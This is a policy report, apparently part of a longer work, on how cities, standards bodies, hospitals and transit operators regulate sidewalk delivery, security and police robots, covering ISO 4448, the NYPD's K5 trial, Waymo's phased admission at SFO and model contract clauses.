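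Makers assess most machines themselves, but an outside body has to take part if a machine's safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behavior. It is debatable whether this includes a pedestrian detector that the maker trains once and then freezes, and the answer will determine how many delivery robots get an independent examination.

The regulation also requires machines that move on their own either to work in an enclosed area or to be able to detect people and obstacles. Only the second option is possible for a sidewalk robot. A human supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine and to stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. Japan goes further and requires the remote operator to be able to drive the robot.

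The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. Software that performs a safety function in a machine counts as high-risk if the machine needs an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties.

The CE mark saves a maker from repeating safety tests in each country, but it doesn't give a robot the right to use a sidewalk. For that, an operator still has to deal with national traffic law and often with the city. Estonia, where Starship developed its robots, changed its traffic law in 2017 to allow them on sidewalks. In Germany, the parcel company Hermes needed special permission to try Starship's robots on the sidewalks of Hamburg in 2016. Britain, outside the EU, has yet to settle whether the robots are legal on its pavements.

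### Can a certificate answer complaints about crowding?

National certification is well suited to complaints about a robot's equipment. When consultants for Japan's economy ministry interviewed organizations of blind and deaf people, the blind representatives asked for sounds when a robot approaches or stops and for a way to contact the operator without an app, and the deaf representatives asked for flashing lights. The sounds should be the same in every city so that blind people who travel don't have to learn new ones.

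The same project surveyed 800 people about faster robots. Over 60 percent of respondents in the trial areas said they would welcome them, although some respondents worried about how close the robots came, how fast they went and when they slowed down. A national test could also measure all three.

National approval doesn't prevent crowding, because a robot can pass every test and still be one of several on the same block. Japan's size limit ensures that a robot fits where a wheelchair fits, but not that the two can pass each other. If each is 70 centimeters wide, they need 1.4 meters to pass, plus any gap between them.

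Supporters of national approval would reply that local bodies should deal with such places, which their position allows. In Japan, though, the local body with that power is the police, who may act against danger or obstruction but have no general authority to decide how many robots a neighborhood should have. The statute doesn't list the number of robots among the details the notice must give. The handbook advises operators to avoid narrow and crowded routes, but mostly because robots that keep stopping are inefficient, so an operator with better robots could reasonably ignore that advice.

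For now, small fleets and the limit of four robots per operator keep the number of robots low. If the association succeeds in raising that limit, Japan will lose an unintended restraint on fleet size, and it has no fleet cap to replace it.

Certification doesn't appear to have ended objections to robots in South Korea, even after more than two years in force. *Should Humans Yield the Sidewalk?* (Yoo, 2026) summarized a BBC report in June that listed South Korea, the United States and Britain as places where people were complaining about pedestrians' rights, robots that break down and block traffic, and lost jobs. The report doesn't show how common these complaints are in South Korea.

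For trials of sidewalk robots at between 6 and 10 kilometers per hour, Japan's police already use a better tool, a permit standard that sets conditions on the sidewalk's width and traffic. Rakuten therefore measured both before choosing Harumi's main avenue. A slower robot needs less space to be safe, but width and traffic still matter at 6 kilometers per hour.

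## Standards written jointly by industry, government and technologists

An industry association wrote Japan's safety test for delivery robots, and companies drafted many of the US state laws. Supporters of joint standards want robot makers, officials and engineers to work together on common rules that a city, state or national regulator could adopt. The two main efforts so far are a workshop in Boston in September 2025 and a planned series of documents called ISO 4448.

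### What each party lacks

A robot company knows its machine's stopping distance, but city staff are the ones who know which blocks fill with schoolchildren at three o'clock, and they can rarely test the brakes themselves. A legislature can bind both the company and the city but often knows little about the machines or the streets. Florida's missing weight limit and the compromise over speed in Coral Gables both fit this pattern.

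A shared standard would let each party do the part it understands, with engineers agreeing on what to measure and cities choosing the values. Bern Grush, who leads the ISO 4448 project, explained in Viodi's *Get Ready for Sidewalk Robots* (2021) that the standard lets a city express its rules in a way companies can understand. POLIS, a network of European cities and regions, joined the early drafting to ensure that local authorities would still set the terms of use, according to *New standards on the way for delivery robots* (Wray, 2021).

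Starship told Wray that it wanted something similar. Its marketing head, Henry Harris-Burland, favored a national definition of the robots and a few universal requirements. Local governments would give consent and adapt the service to their streets, which is much more control than Iowa's law gives its cities.

ISO 13482, from 2014, covers robots that carry things, guide people or patrol. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) found that it has no requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, and that it is based on the assumption that the hazards in public are the same as those in a home or office.

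MassRobotics, which hosted the Boston workshop, warns that without coordination, cities will end up with fragmented rules and ban robots after incidents. Robots have kept spreading under local rules, so the stronger reason to coordinate is to help the people who encounter them, such as blind travelers who rely on consistent sounds.

### The Boston workshop and a collision at a bus stop

MassRobotics, ASTM International, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Urban Robotics Foundation ran the workshop on September 25, 2025. ASTM publishes technical standards, and NIST is the US government's measurement institute. The foundation is a not-for-profit created in 2021, according to Innovation Factory, and Grush is its executive director.

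The guests came from government, industry, healthcare and several other fields, but the organizers listed no pedestrian or disability groups among them and asked accessibility advocates for comments only afterward. People who comment on a finished summary have less influence than people who help write it. MassRobotics published neither the guests' names nor how many came from each field, so outsiders can't tell whether companies outnumbered officials.

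The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) announced the organizers' full report in April. MassRobotics' *Reports and Studies* lists it as *Robots in Public: Building the Governance Framework for Shared Human–Robot Spaces*. The organizers' summary describes each proposal only briefly, so an invented case may help show how the proposals would work. Suppose a delivery robot knocks the cane out of a blind man's hand at a crowded bus stop.

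Registration would let people find out who operates a robot by tying a number on the machine to an operator, as Los Angeles already does with its Braille signs. Grush also wants an electronic signal, so that sensors in the street can count robots and detect any that aren't scheduled to be there, according to Traffic Technology Today's *How R2D2 is inspiring sidewalk robot safety*. The concern is hacking, since a few hijacked robots could be dangerous. A city that installed such sensors would have to decide what else they may record.

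The operator would then file an incident report in a standard format, with limited "black box" data, perhaps the robot's speed, braking and distance from the man in the last half minute. The data would be limited because the robot's cameras may also have filmed everyone else at the stop. The organizers modeled this on aviation, where safety reports help the whole industry learn. Los Angeles collects collision reports only for itself, but if every operator used the same format, an engineer could check whether robots had hit canes in other cities too.

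If the reports showed a pattern, the safety test could change. The workshop favored outcome-based requirements, which state what a robot must achieve and leave the method to the maker. For example, a robot might have to detect a white cane and stop before touching it, whether it uses lidar or cameras. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when sensors improve, but someone has to run the test and decide what counts as a pass. Washington's field test with disabled pedestrians is the closest example in the United States.

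The city could also keep robots away from that bus stop during the evening rush and allow them at ten in the morning. The organizers want operating rules to depend on how crowded the sidewalk is, as well as on place and time. Such a rule is harder to write than a curfew because the robot or the city has to measure the crowding.

A clear signal might have prevented the collision. Grush imagines short sounds, like those of R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, that mean "excuse me", "thank you" or an apology. People would have to understand them on first hearing, because most people who encounter a robot just happen to be there, waiting for a bus or walking to work, as Høystad (2026) writes in a design thesis at Delft University of Technology. Workshop participants also wanted emergency crews to be able to identify a robot quickly and intervene, so that paramedics at the bus stop could get it out of their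 way.

MassRobotics says that none of these frameworks needs new technology or sweeping regulation. This is plausible for registration and incident reports, which cities could require immediately, but less convincing for signals, because there is no agreement yet on which sounds and lights to use.

### ISO 4448, part by part

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and its committee on intelligent transport systems is responsible for the 4448 series. The work began with 24 participants, half of them cities. In March 2021 the plan was to produce four parts, about one a year. By the autumn of 2023 the plan had grown to 16 parts, according to Urban Robotics Foundation's *ISO-4448*, and the working group had 165 registered members from 21 countries.

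ISO has published only Part 1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024). It is a technical report, which describes a subject and sets no requirements. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of Part 2 to October 9, 2025 on its project page, *Intelligent transport systems*. Comments on the working draft closed on November 17. Part 3 was still a proposal in January 2026 and became an approved project on May 4.

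| Part | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview and definitions | Out since August 2024, as a technical report |
| 2 | Operational concepts | Working draft of a technical report |
| 3 | Journey meso-planning | Approved project since May 2026, planned as a technical specification |
| 5 | Access to pathways | Preliminary proposal, May 2024 |
| 6 | Sufficient journey planning | Preliminary proposal, May 2024 |
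| 7 | Behavior on pathways | Preliminary proposal, May 2024 |
| 8 | Signals from robots to people | Preliminary proposal, May 2024 |
| 10 | Suitability of pathways | Preliminary proposal, May 2024 |

The part numbering is unstable. ISO first reserved Part 3 for security, privacy and testing, but the present Part 3 covers much the same ground as the old Part 6. Other planned parts cover post-crash procedures, map maintenance, robots that carry passengers and performance in bad weather. Some drafts, including one on behavior, have circulated among the foundation's members since at least 2023, so the work is further along than the official stages suggest.

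Part 3 covers meso-planning, the stage between planning a whole route in advance and adjusting steering from moment to moment. It lets a robot detect a barrier well before reaching it. For example, the robot could wait at the corner if a wheelchair were coming along a narrow path. Without meso-planning, it may enter the path, meet the wheelchair halfway and stop. This is a common complaint, and Vice Mayor Anderson raised roughly the same one in Coral Gables.

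### Shy distance, standing aside and the recorder

Shy distance is the minimum gap that a robot "must attempt to maintain" from bystanders. Part 1 lets a public authority set this distance and uses it as a unit in other rules, so a city could adjust all the gaps based on it by changing one number. A robot might pass another robot at half a shy distance, or have to stay three shy distances behind a person it is following. If the city set the shy distance at 60 centimeters, those gaps would be 30 centimeters and 1.8 meters.

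The 60-centimeter gap would also determine which sidewalks are too narrow for passing. A robot and a wheelchair of the maximum width in Japan would need 2 meters to pass, instead of 1.4 with no gap. On a narrower sidewalk, the robot would have to wait somewhere else. But because of the word "attempt," a robot that tried to keep its distance and failed might still comply.

The drafts also call for robots to stand aside. Grush, the project's leader, thinks a rule requiring robots to always yield is too simple. In the World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025), he gives the examples of an automated wheelchair carrying a passenger and a robot rushing medical supplies to a cardiac patient. Such exceptions seem reasonable, but Grush asks what would stop a logistics company from programming its robots to exaggerate their priority. A regulator could reduce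 this problem by granting priority only to particular registered machines, excluding dinner delivery robots, so that a robot's own signal wouldn't be enough.

Part 1 also states that a law treating a robot like a pedestrian only describes how the machine should behave and how drivers should treat it, and does not give the robot rights. The operator is responsible for whatever choices the robot appears to make.

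A journey data recorder would keep evidence of how the robot behaved. Part 1 lists seven uses for it, including investigating complaints, reconstructing events, comparing operators on shy distance and deciding whether to renew a license. The recorder would fill part of the gap in the Los Angeles collision reports, but it would miss some cases of obstruction if it measured only distance. If a robot stops in the middle of a narrow path and a wheelchair user halts two meters away, the log would show compliance. The recorder would also need to measure how long the robot stood still with a person in front of it.

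The series is also meant to deal with crowding, which Japan's certificate doesn't cover. Part 1 describes two methods. Under the simpler one, a city would admit robots to a zone during certain time slots. Under the other, each robot would receive an electronic trip plan with its start and end points, path segments and starting time. A city could then limit the number of robots on a single block, which a fleet cap based on depots can't do.

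Trip plans would also make it easier to charge for sidewalk use, which would revive the worry about councils profiting from robots. The plans would give the authority a record of where each delivery went, but Part 1 leaves privacy and data retention to local jurisdictions, so a city that adopted trip plans would have to write its own protections.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

ISO has no power over a robot operator, so a city that wants to enforce part of the standard has to write it into a permit. With shy distance this would take five steps:

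1. The city takes the definition from Part 1, which is already available.
2. Its engineers choose a distance after measuring the sidewalks where robots will run.
3. The city writes the definition, the distance and the edition of the standard into its permit conditions. Without a fixed edition, a later ISO revision might change the city's rule without a local decision.
4. The operator accepts the permit, and the distance becomes a condition like the speed limit.
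5. The city checks recorded data or watches robots on the street. After a breach, it can suspend the permit or cut the fleet, as Los Angeles can under its own rules.

The fifth step is the hard one for now. ISO has not issued a specification for the recorder, so the city would have to say what data it wants.

State law can block this route. An Iowa city can't require a license, so it has no permit in which to cite a standard. A Missouri city could probably set a shy distance, but an operator could challenge a sound or light requirement as a rule about design. In those states, the legislature itself would have to cite the standard.

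Purchasing contracts are a simpler route when a public body is the customer. A city that buys a sidewalk sweeper can refuse any machine that doesn't meet the standard. Moe and Andrews, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggest that cities also demand security audits before signing, along with incident reports and a list of the networks the robot depends on. Cities don't have this leverage over food delivery robots, because the customer is a restaurant or an app.

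National governments can write a standard into their own regulations. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, reprinted by JSAE, Japan's society of automotive engineers, requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for technical regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. The duty also applies when a standard's "completion is imminent", but most of ISO 4448 is far from completion. Moe and Andrews cite OSHA's robot guidance as an American precedent for borrowing from ISO, but guidance is weaker than a regulation.

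Cities could also adopt a complete model code. Viewpoint Vancouver's *How will Robotic Deliveries Use the Sidewalk?* (2022) described this as a key intention of ISO 4448. Part 1 likewise describes a future "standard, enforceable traffic code for the sidewalk". A small town could pass the code as an ordinance and fill in its own speeds and distances. Most of the code would come from Part 7, which is still a proposal.

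### Three questions about one robot

A city that has to decide this year can't wait for Part 7. Moe and Andrews propose three questions to help officials find the rules they already have and notice where they have none: what kind of space the robot occupies, what kind of interaction it creates, and what infrastructure it depends on. Officials could ask these questions about, for example, a delivery robot that carries a meal through one of Chicago's pilot neighborhoods.

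A delivery robot travels on a public right-of-way. Moe and Andrews divide a city block into private spaces, semipublic spaces such as malls and subway platforms, public rights-of-way and airspace. Each space adds rules to those that apply in the one before it. Product safety rules, liability law and insurance requirements apply to the robot as they would to a vacuum cleaner at home. On the sidewalk, the Americans with Disabilities Act, commercial permits and traffic law apply as well. If the customer lives on a campus, the robot also needs permission from whoever runs it, so one trip can fall under two sets of rules.

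Delivery robots interact with strangers who haven't consented, and the first gap in the rules is in right-of-way law, which legislators wrote for humans. Until better rules exist, Chicago could require operators to keep their robots a shy distance from pedestrians. The robots also film the people they pass, and the city can apply laws on security cameras and biometric data, under which residents have already sued Coco and Serve.

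A delivery robot relies on a mobile network and a remote supervisor. Moe and Andrews call this medium coupling, which means that a system can fail for reasons outside it. Their example is a 2016 cyberattack on the heating controllers of two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland, which left residents without heat for about a week in freezing weather. If Chicago's mobile network failed during a snowstorm, dozens of robots could stop on the sidewalks at once. A permit could require the operator to keep enough staff to collect them. After a blackout in San Francisco stalled robotaxis in the street, Moe and Andrews suggested minimum staffing and backup capacity for them.

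The exercise gives Chicago three things to write: a rule on yielding, limits on stored video and a plan for a failure of the whole fleet. Moe and Andrews add that a city should have one contact point for robot incidents and a standing channel between local officials and emergency services. A city needs no new state or federal power to set up either.

The questions are less useful for deciding whether to allow the robots at all. Someone who believes that sidewalks are for people would accept every answer about tools and still want the robots banned. The questions also don't settle whether the state or the city should act when both could.

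### Slow drafting, paid texts and missing walkers

The drafting has been very slow. Innovation Factory's *Urban Robotics Foundation* gave 2025 as the target for completing the series, but at the end of 2026 only one introductory report is out. Meanwhile, robot fleets have multiplied. By the time ISO issues its rules on behavior, most large cities will probably have written their own, and companies will have designed thousands of robots to follow those rules.

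Part of the delay comes from the time it takes people from 21 countries to agree. A full International Standard needs approval from at least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO (2026). The 4448 parts are technical reports and specifications, which face lighter requirements, so voting rules don't explain much of the wait. But cities can use the ideas before the text is final. Los Angeles did something like this in 2021, when it built its permit on MDS, the data format that scooter companies already used. The foundation that publishes MDS seems interested in robot rules too. MassRobotics' *Robots in Public* lists the foundation's director as a guest at a public discussion on June 18 with the people who wrote the Boston report.

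Another complaint is the cost of reading the standards. ISO (2024) charges 135 Swiss francs for the 24-page Part 1, although large extracts are free online. At that price, all 16 parts would cost 2,160 francs. That is a small expense for Serve, but a walking group might have to pay it to find out what a permit requires. A city can solve most of the problem by stating each duty in its own words in the permit and citing the standard as the technical reference. It should refuse to adopt any clause that residents can't read for free.

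Critics also say that industry has more seats than the public. The evidence on this is mixed. In 2021 the ISO project included 12 cities and the CNIB Foundation, a Canadian charity for blind people, but no delivery robot companies. Lui Greco of CNIB found the involvement of accessibility groups encouraging and "somewhat unique". Viodi's *Coordinating Robots Across Town and Across Country* (2022) reported that the Urban Robotics Foundation's members by then included delivery companies as well as cities. In 2024 Serve became a financial sponsor of the foundation's guide for regulators, according to the foundation's *PMR News and Events* (2024). A company that pays for advice to its own regulators has an interest in what the advice says, even if nobody asks for a change.

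The working group hasn't published a breakdown of its 165 members by employer, so outsiders can't tell how many work for industry. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and the British one takes public comments on drafts such as ISO's proposal for Part 3. But a company can pay an engineer to review drafts for years, while a small charity usually can't. Cities or national governments could pay disability groups to take part, which would cost little compared with a permit program. The project also depends heavily on Grush, who leads the ISO work and runs a foundation that helped to organize the Boston workshop. A wider group of drafters would make the two efforts better checks on each other.

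Standards bodies don't inspect robots or fine operators. According to *Building a framework for problem solving*, guidance from NACTO, the US association of city transportation officials, robotaxi companies are unlikely to hand over data such as incident information and fleet size unless a city formally requires it. Delivery companies would probably treat a voluntary recorder the same way, particularly if its data might lead to them losing a permit. A standard recorder would make enforcement cheaper, since one analyst could compare every operator's data in the same format, but the city would still have to demand the data and send someone to check it.

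## Robots in hospitals, stations, airports and other managed buildings

Unlike a city dealing with delivery robots on its sidewalks, a hospital can require incident data in its contract with a robot company and stop paying if the reports don't arrive.

### Owner and customer

The organization that runs a building can let a robot into the lobby but not the wards, or only between midnight and six in the morning. It usually leases the robot or grants access to the company that operates it, so it can set conditions in the contract. When the contract runs out, the organization can decline to renew it without holding a hearing or proving that the robot did any harm.

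State preemption mostly limits cities as regulators, not as building owners. Iowa's robot statute bars cities from requiring a license for robots to use their sidewalks, but it covers roads and pedestrian areas and probably gives robots no right to enter a public hospital. A city can therefore have little say over robots on the sidewalk outside its library but full control over those entering the building.

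Some managers have dropped security robots after trying them. Proof News found at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. The count relies on news articles and replies from contract holders, so it probably misses many private buildings. In 2024, San Antonio's airport spent a month testing a robot from Knightscope, the company with the most contracts in the count. The robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way, and it responded poorly when a door alarm sounded. The airport turned down a one-year, $21,000 lease. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial in a downtown park after less than ten months, partly because the robot had led to no tickets or arrests.

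Neither place gave privacy or crowding as its reason. Managers have a much stronger interest in dropping a robot that doesn't work than one that works well but bothers visitors.

### A medicine run through a hospital

A transport robot such as Moxi may go through a locked door, ride an elevator and travel along a ward corridor on one delivery. Some robots call the elevator over a wireless link, and others press the button with an arm. No US rulebook covers the whole trip, but several older rules apply to parts of it.

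The strictest rules are fire rules. Hospitals that take Medicare patients must follow the 2012 edition of the National Fire Protection Association's Life Safety Code. It allows wheeled equipment to stand in a wide hospital corridor only if five feet remain clear and the equipment is in use, for emergencies, or for moving patients. A robot making a delivery probably counts as a cart in use, but one that charges in the corridor for an hour probably doesn't, so the hospital needs a separate room for charging. The hospital's fire plan must also cover how staff move such equipment in an emergency. Magnets hold many corridor fire doors open until the alarm sounds, and a robot stopped in the doorway would keep the door from closing.

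Federal rules also require every Medicare hospital to run an infection control program, but they leave much of the detail to the hospital. If a robot goes from an isolation ward to the pharmacy, someone at the hospital has to decide who wipes it down, how often and with what.

Workplace safety law protects nurses. OSHA has no standard written specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards. That duty doesn't extend to patients and visitors, because they aren't employees. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects them in one respect, by generally requiring accessible routes through the building to be at least 36 inches wide. A robot parked beside a reception desk can easily take up that space.

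Hospital robots often use the same Wi-Fi as the patient record system, according to Issues in Science and Technology. An attacker who took over a robot might get closer to the records, and a network failure could stop every robot in the building and cut off staff access to patients' charts at the same time. Hospitals can reduce both risks by putting the robots on a separate network and having staff practice making deliveries by hand.

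### The police robot at Times Square

New York's police department began a trial of Knightscope's K5 robot at the Times Square subway station on September 22, 2023. The K5 stands five feet two inches tall, weighs about 400 pounds and moves at up to 3 miles per hour. It patrolled one passageway from midnight to 6 a.m. Mayor Eric Adams said it would stay off the platforms, although some later accounts describe it as patrolling them. He also said it would record video but not sound, and would not use facial recognition. Riders could press a button to speak to a person.

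Police1 reported that two officers had to accompany the robot at all times, and that Adams promised they would leave once the trial ended. Adams called the robot a good investment at $9 an hour. According to Fox News' *‘Kind of scary’*, the department spent $12,250 on the lease. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* cited a report that the robot had been in storage since early December, about two months before the public learned that the trial was over. If it worked six hours every night until it went into storage, it ran for about 450 hours, and the lease cost roughly $27 an hour, not including the officers' pay.

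Critics called the NYPD's subway robot "a trash can on wheels" and "surveillance theater". When the trial ended, a Legal Aid Society lawyer called it an "unnecessary expense and public gimmick" (*Statement in Response to Reporting that the NYPD Subway Robot*, 2024).

The official record does not show whether the robot did any good. The city's police inspector general asked for information on the results and received none, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024). The police department supplied only a deployment plan, dated two weeks after the trial began, and said it had no plans to use the robot again. A manager can end a trial without explaining why, so other transit systems learned very little from this one.

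### Disclosure laws and approval laws

The inspector general was able to ask because of the POST Act of 2020, a New York law on police surveillance tools. It requires the police to publish a policy for each new tool at least 90 days before using it. The public has 45 days to comment. The police commissioner must then consider the comments and issue a final policy within another 45 days, but can go ahead even if every comment opposes the tool.

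The police avoided that process for the K5. They treated it as an enhancement to "situational awareness cameras", a category with an existing policy, and published an addendum on the day they announced the robot. The Legal Aid Society complained that a new kind of tool needed a new policy. The New York City Department of Investigation found that an addendum was legally sufficient but that its contents were inadequate. According to the policy, there were no known health or safety issues, although a K5 had run over a toddler at a shopping center in 2016. The policy also required a request and a supervisor's approval to use such cameras, but the robot patrolled every night on a route the chief of transit had approved once.

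The council closed much of this gap in April 2025. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56* (2025) lists "cameras attached to autonomous robots" as an example of a distinct technology that needs its own policy. The police must now look for physical hazards, including those in the manufacturer's warnings, and disclose them. The maker of the police's robot dog tells operators to keep people at least two meters away, and the department had sent one into a residential building.

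In San Diego, the city council must approve a surveillance tool before the police can use it. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *TRUST Ordinance Compliance Guide* (2026) lists the stages, which include an impact report, a use policy, a review by the board and a council vote. Residents can learn from one such report, the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report SWAT FirstLook (Gen 2) Robot* (2024), that officers can throw this small robot into a building and use its four cameras and audio link to see and hear inside before they enter. The Berkeley Municipal Code also requires the council to approve a use policy first.

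A city council can set conditions when it votes on whether the police may accept a donated robot. KFI AM 640's *City Council Votes to Accept Donation of LAPD Robot Dog* (2023) reported that the Los Angeles council voted 8 to 4 to accept a robot dog worth $277,917, after more than an hour of public comment against it. The council required quarterly reports on where the police used the robot and what happened, and kept the power to suspend its use. New York's inspector general looked for reports of this kind there and found none.

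Approval laws have gaps too. San Diego amended its ordinance in 2024 to exempt tools such as databases and security cameras from public review, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). A police department could try to avoid review by describing a patrol robot as a mobile security camera. New York's police similarly presented the K5 in 2023 as an addition to the subway's existing cameras.

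These laws bind only public agencies, and usually only the police. A shopping mall can lease the same K5 without telling anyone. Restore The Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* says that police in San Francisco got around that city's ordinance by using private businesses' cameras to watch protests. Activists then won a rule that requires police to seek approval before using surveillance equipment in certain business districts. Cities that regulate police robots should probably also require police to seek approval before using footage from private robots.

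### San Francisco airport admits Waymo in stages

California licenses robotaxis, and its cities have little power to keep them off the streets. But San Francisco International Airport made Waymo, Google's sister company, pass two test phases before it could sell rides there. The airport is outside the city, in San Mateo County (Pena, 2025, *Waymo set to bring robotaxi services to SFO*), so San Francisco's power over it comes from owning it.

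The process began in March 2025, when the mayor allowed Waymo to map the airport's roads. That September the airport issued a pilot permit for designated roads, which the San Francisco Mayor's Office's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO* described as having three phases:

1. Waymo tested the cars in self-driving mode with a trained specialist behind the wheel.
2. The cars drove without a specialist, but only Waymo employees and designated airport staff could ride.
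3. Paying customers could ride.

The last phase began on January 29, 2026, for selected passengers. San Francisco International Airport's *Waymo Approved to Begin Passenger Service at SFO* (2026) gives the rental car center as the pickup point, a short ride from the terminals on the airport's train. The original plan was to use a different area, also a train ride away. An airport can use a condition like this to keep a new service off its busiest curb until it has some experience with the service, but the extra transfer is harder for travelers with heavy luggage.

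Waymo needs the state's permission to carry passengers and the airport's permission to do so on airport property. Because of a condition in its state certificate, Waymo (2025) wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, to say that the airport had authorized it to operate there. The airport can also end the arrangement fairly easily. According to TechCrunch's *Waymo approved to start testing autonomous vehicles at San Francisco International Airport*, a Waymo spokesperson said that paid rides would continue month to month while the two sides worked on a longer permit.

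Other managers could copy San Francisco's phased approach. A hospital might first run a robot at night with an escort, then let it serve one ward, and only then let it into the public corridors. The weakness of San Francisco's version is that the mayor's office announced strict safety and reporting conditions without listing them, so the public can't know or judge what Waymo had to show before each phase. The mayor also enthusiastically supported the service, and a landlord that wants a tenant to succeed may assess it less strictly.

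### Two standards and the robots they miss

A building manager can ask for proof that a robot meets a recognized safety standard. The most relevant are ISO 13482 and UL 3300, which comes from the American safety organization UL.

In mid-2026 the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was still current, and its replacement had reached the final draft, according to ISO's project page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The draft that ISO put to a vote in 2024 covers physical dangers such as battery faults, collisions, tipping over under a load, and brake or speed-control failures. It adds requirements on cybersecurity, data privacy and robots that ride elevators, with examples of how to test whether a robot boards safely. But its scope is still "limited primarily to human safety", so a robot could comply with it and still be a considerable nuisance. The draft specifically addresses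 wear from cleaning and disinfection only for wearable robots, even though hospital staff would have to wipe down a transport robot regularly.

UL 3300 is newer, and its current edition dates from May 2024. The American National Standards Institute's store lists it as UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025). The standard applies to commercial robots that work without a trained person standing by. UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* explains the main tests. UL sorts robots into classes by height and mass, each with its own speed limits and rules for detecting and avoiding objects. Robots must give sound and light signals, and any arms must not trap a person. They must respond appropriately when a child or a disabled person does something unexpected, and they must not cause fires or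 shocks, including while charging.

Both standards leave out machines that a manager might expect them to cover.

| Robot | ISO 13482 (2024 draft) | UL 3300 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital transport robot | Covered, unless it is a medical device | Covered, but not material-handling robots in restricted areas |
| Robot that lifts or steadies patients | Excluded if it is a medical device | Excluded |
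| Commercial floor cleaner | Excluded where another standard applies | Excluded where another standard applies |
| Security robot in a mall | Covered | Covered, though extra requirements may apply |
| Police patrol robot | Probably excluded as a "public force" robot | No express exclusion, though extra requirements may apply |

So the same K5 could fall under the ISO standard in a mall but not on a police-run subway patrol. A manager should ask for the certificate that fits the machine and the job, because a supplier can truthfully advertise compliance with a standard that doesn't cover infection, exit routes or how long the robot keeps its video.

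### Six clauses for a contract

A contract can fill these gaps. The wording below would suit a hospital or station that leases a few robots, but the numbers are only starting points.

1. *The supplier shall report every collision, blocked exit and unplanned stop of more than five minutes within 24 hours, and shall keep the robot's sensor log for each.* This prevents a trial from ending with no record of what happened, as New York's did. Including stops also catches obstructions.
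2. *The supplier shall delete all video after seven days unless the manager asks to keep it for a reported incident, and shall give it to no one else without the manager's written consent or a legal order.* This prevents an archive of patients and commuters from building up. The K5 kept 30 days of video.
3. *Anyone nearby shall be able to stop the robot with a marked button, and one member of staff shall be able to move it by hand afterward. On a fire alarm it shall clear doorways, elevators and exit routes before it parks.* An emergency stop alone can make matters worse if it leaves a 400-pound machine in front of a fire door.
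4. *The supplier shall answer a telephone line within two minutes whenever the robot is in service, and the manager shall name an employee on each shift who can take it out of service.* This prevents a nurse or station agent from having to deal with a broken robot while nobody knows who is in charge of it.
5. *The supplier shall not add sound recording, facial recognition or license-plate reading without a signed amendment.* Robots can gain abilities after delivery, and this prevents a software update from turning a floor cleaner into a surveillance tool.
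6. *The manager may end the contract on 30 days' notice without penalty, and may publish clauses 1 to 5 and the number of incidents.* This prevents a poor robot from staying because the lease has a year to run, and it gives other buildings something to learn from.

A hospital whose robots share a network with patient records should add the security audit that Issues in Science and Technology recommends. A small clinic may struggle to get a national supplier to accept any of these terms. Transit agencies and hospital groups could agree on a common list of terms and refuse to lease from companies that reject it.

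### Does a contract bypass public debate?

People who walk past the robot aren't parties to the contract, so they usually can't enforce its terms and often can't read them. Critics of surveillance tools add that debate comes too late once a public body has signed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that San Diego police had signed a new deal with the surveillance company Flock while hundreds of residents were coming to city hall to oppose Flock's technology. Homayra Yusufi, a leader of a local coalition, said that the city had used a "technical loophole" to sign "in the dark".

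For public bodies, the remedy is to hold the vote before signing the contract. The American Civil Liberties Union's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) would require council approval before a city seeks proposals for surveillance technology or agrees to acquire it. Tech Policy Press' *No More Surprise NYPD Robots* argues for a similar rule in New York that would also cover contract renewals. Renewals matter because a small trial can pass unnoticed and then become a permanent service. A council that votes before the bidding doesn't yet know the price or the supplier, so it should review the final contract if either differs from what it was told.

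A council vote is sensible when a robot records identifiable people or when the police can use what it records. A floor cleaner that meets neither condition can go through ordinary purchasing. If the council had to approve every floor cleaner at the airport, it would soon approve them all without reading the papers.

Shoppers who dislike a mall's security robot can go elsewhere, which gives the mall some reason to listen to them, but emergency patients can't choose a hospital by its robots. Fire, disability and biometric privacy laws apply to a private hospital whatever its contract with the robot supplier says, but patients can't learn from those laws what the robot films. A state could require hospitals to post at the entrance the retention period for images and the telephone number given in the robot contract. The supplier might have good reason to keep its price confidential, but that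 reason doesn't apply to how long it stores pictures of patients.

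## How often robots hurt or obstruct people

A hospital can require a report each time a robot blocks a door. On sidewalks, most evidence of harm comes from the robot companies, which want to keep operating there, and from pedestrians angry enough to complain. Chicago has plenty of evidence from both, and the two sources give very different impressions of the harm.

### Chicago's two counts

Coco and Serve robots together covered nearly 30,000 miles of Chicago sidewalk in 2025, and the companies reported only a few safety incidents, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. In some, only the robots were damaged. A Coco robot ended up in a canal in July, and in December someone apparently flipped three Serve robots, one of them during a delivery.

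The petition to pause the program has a field where signers can describe incidents. The field had over 350 entries by December 8, 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and more than 1,000 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026).

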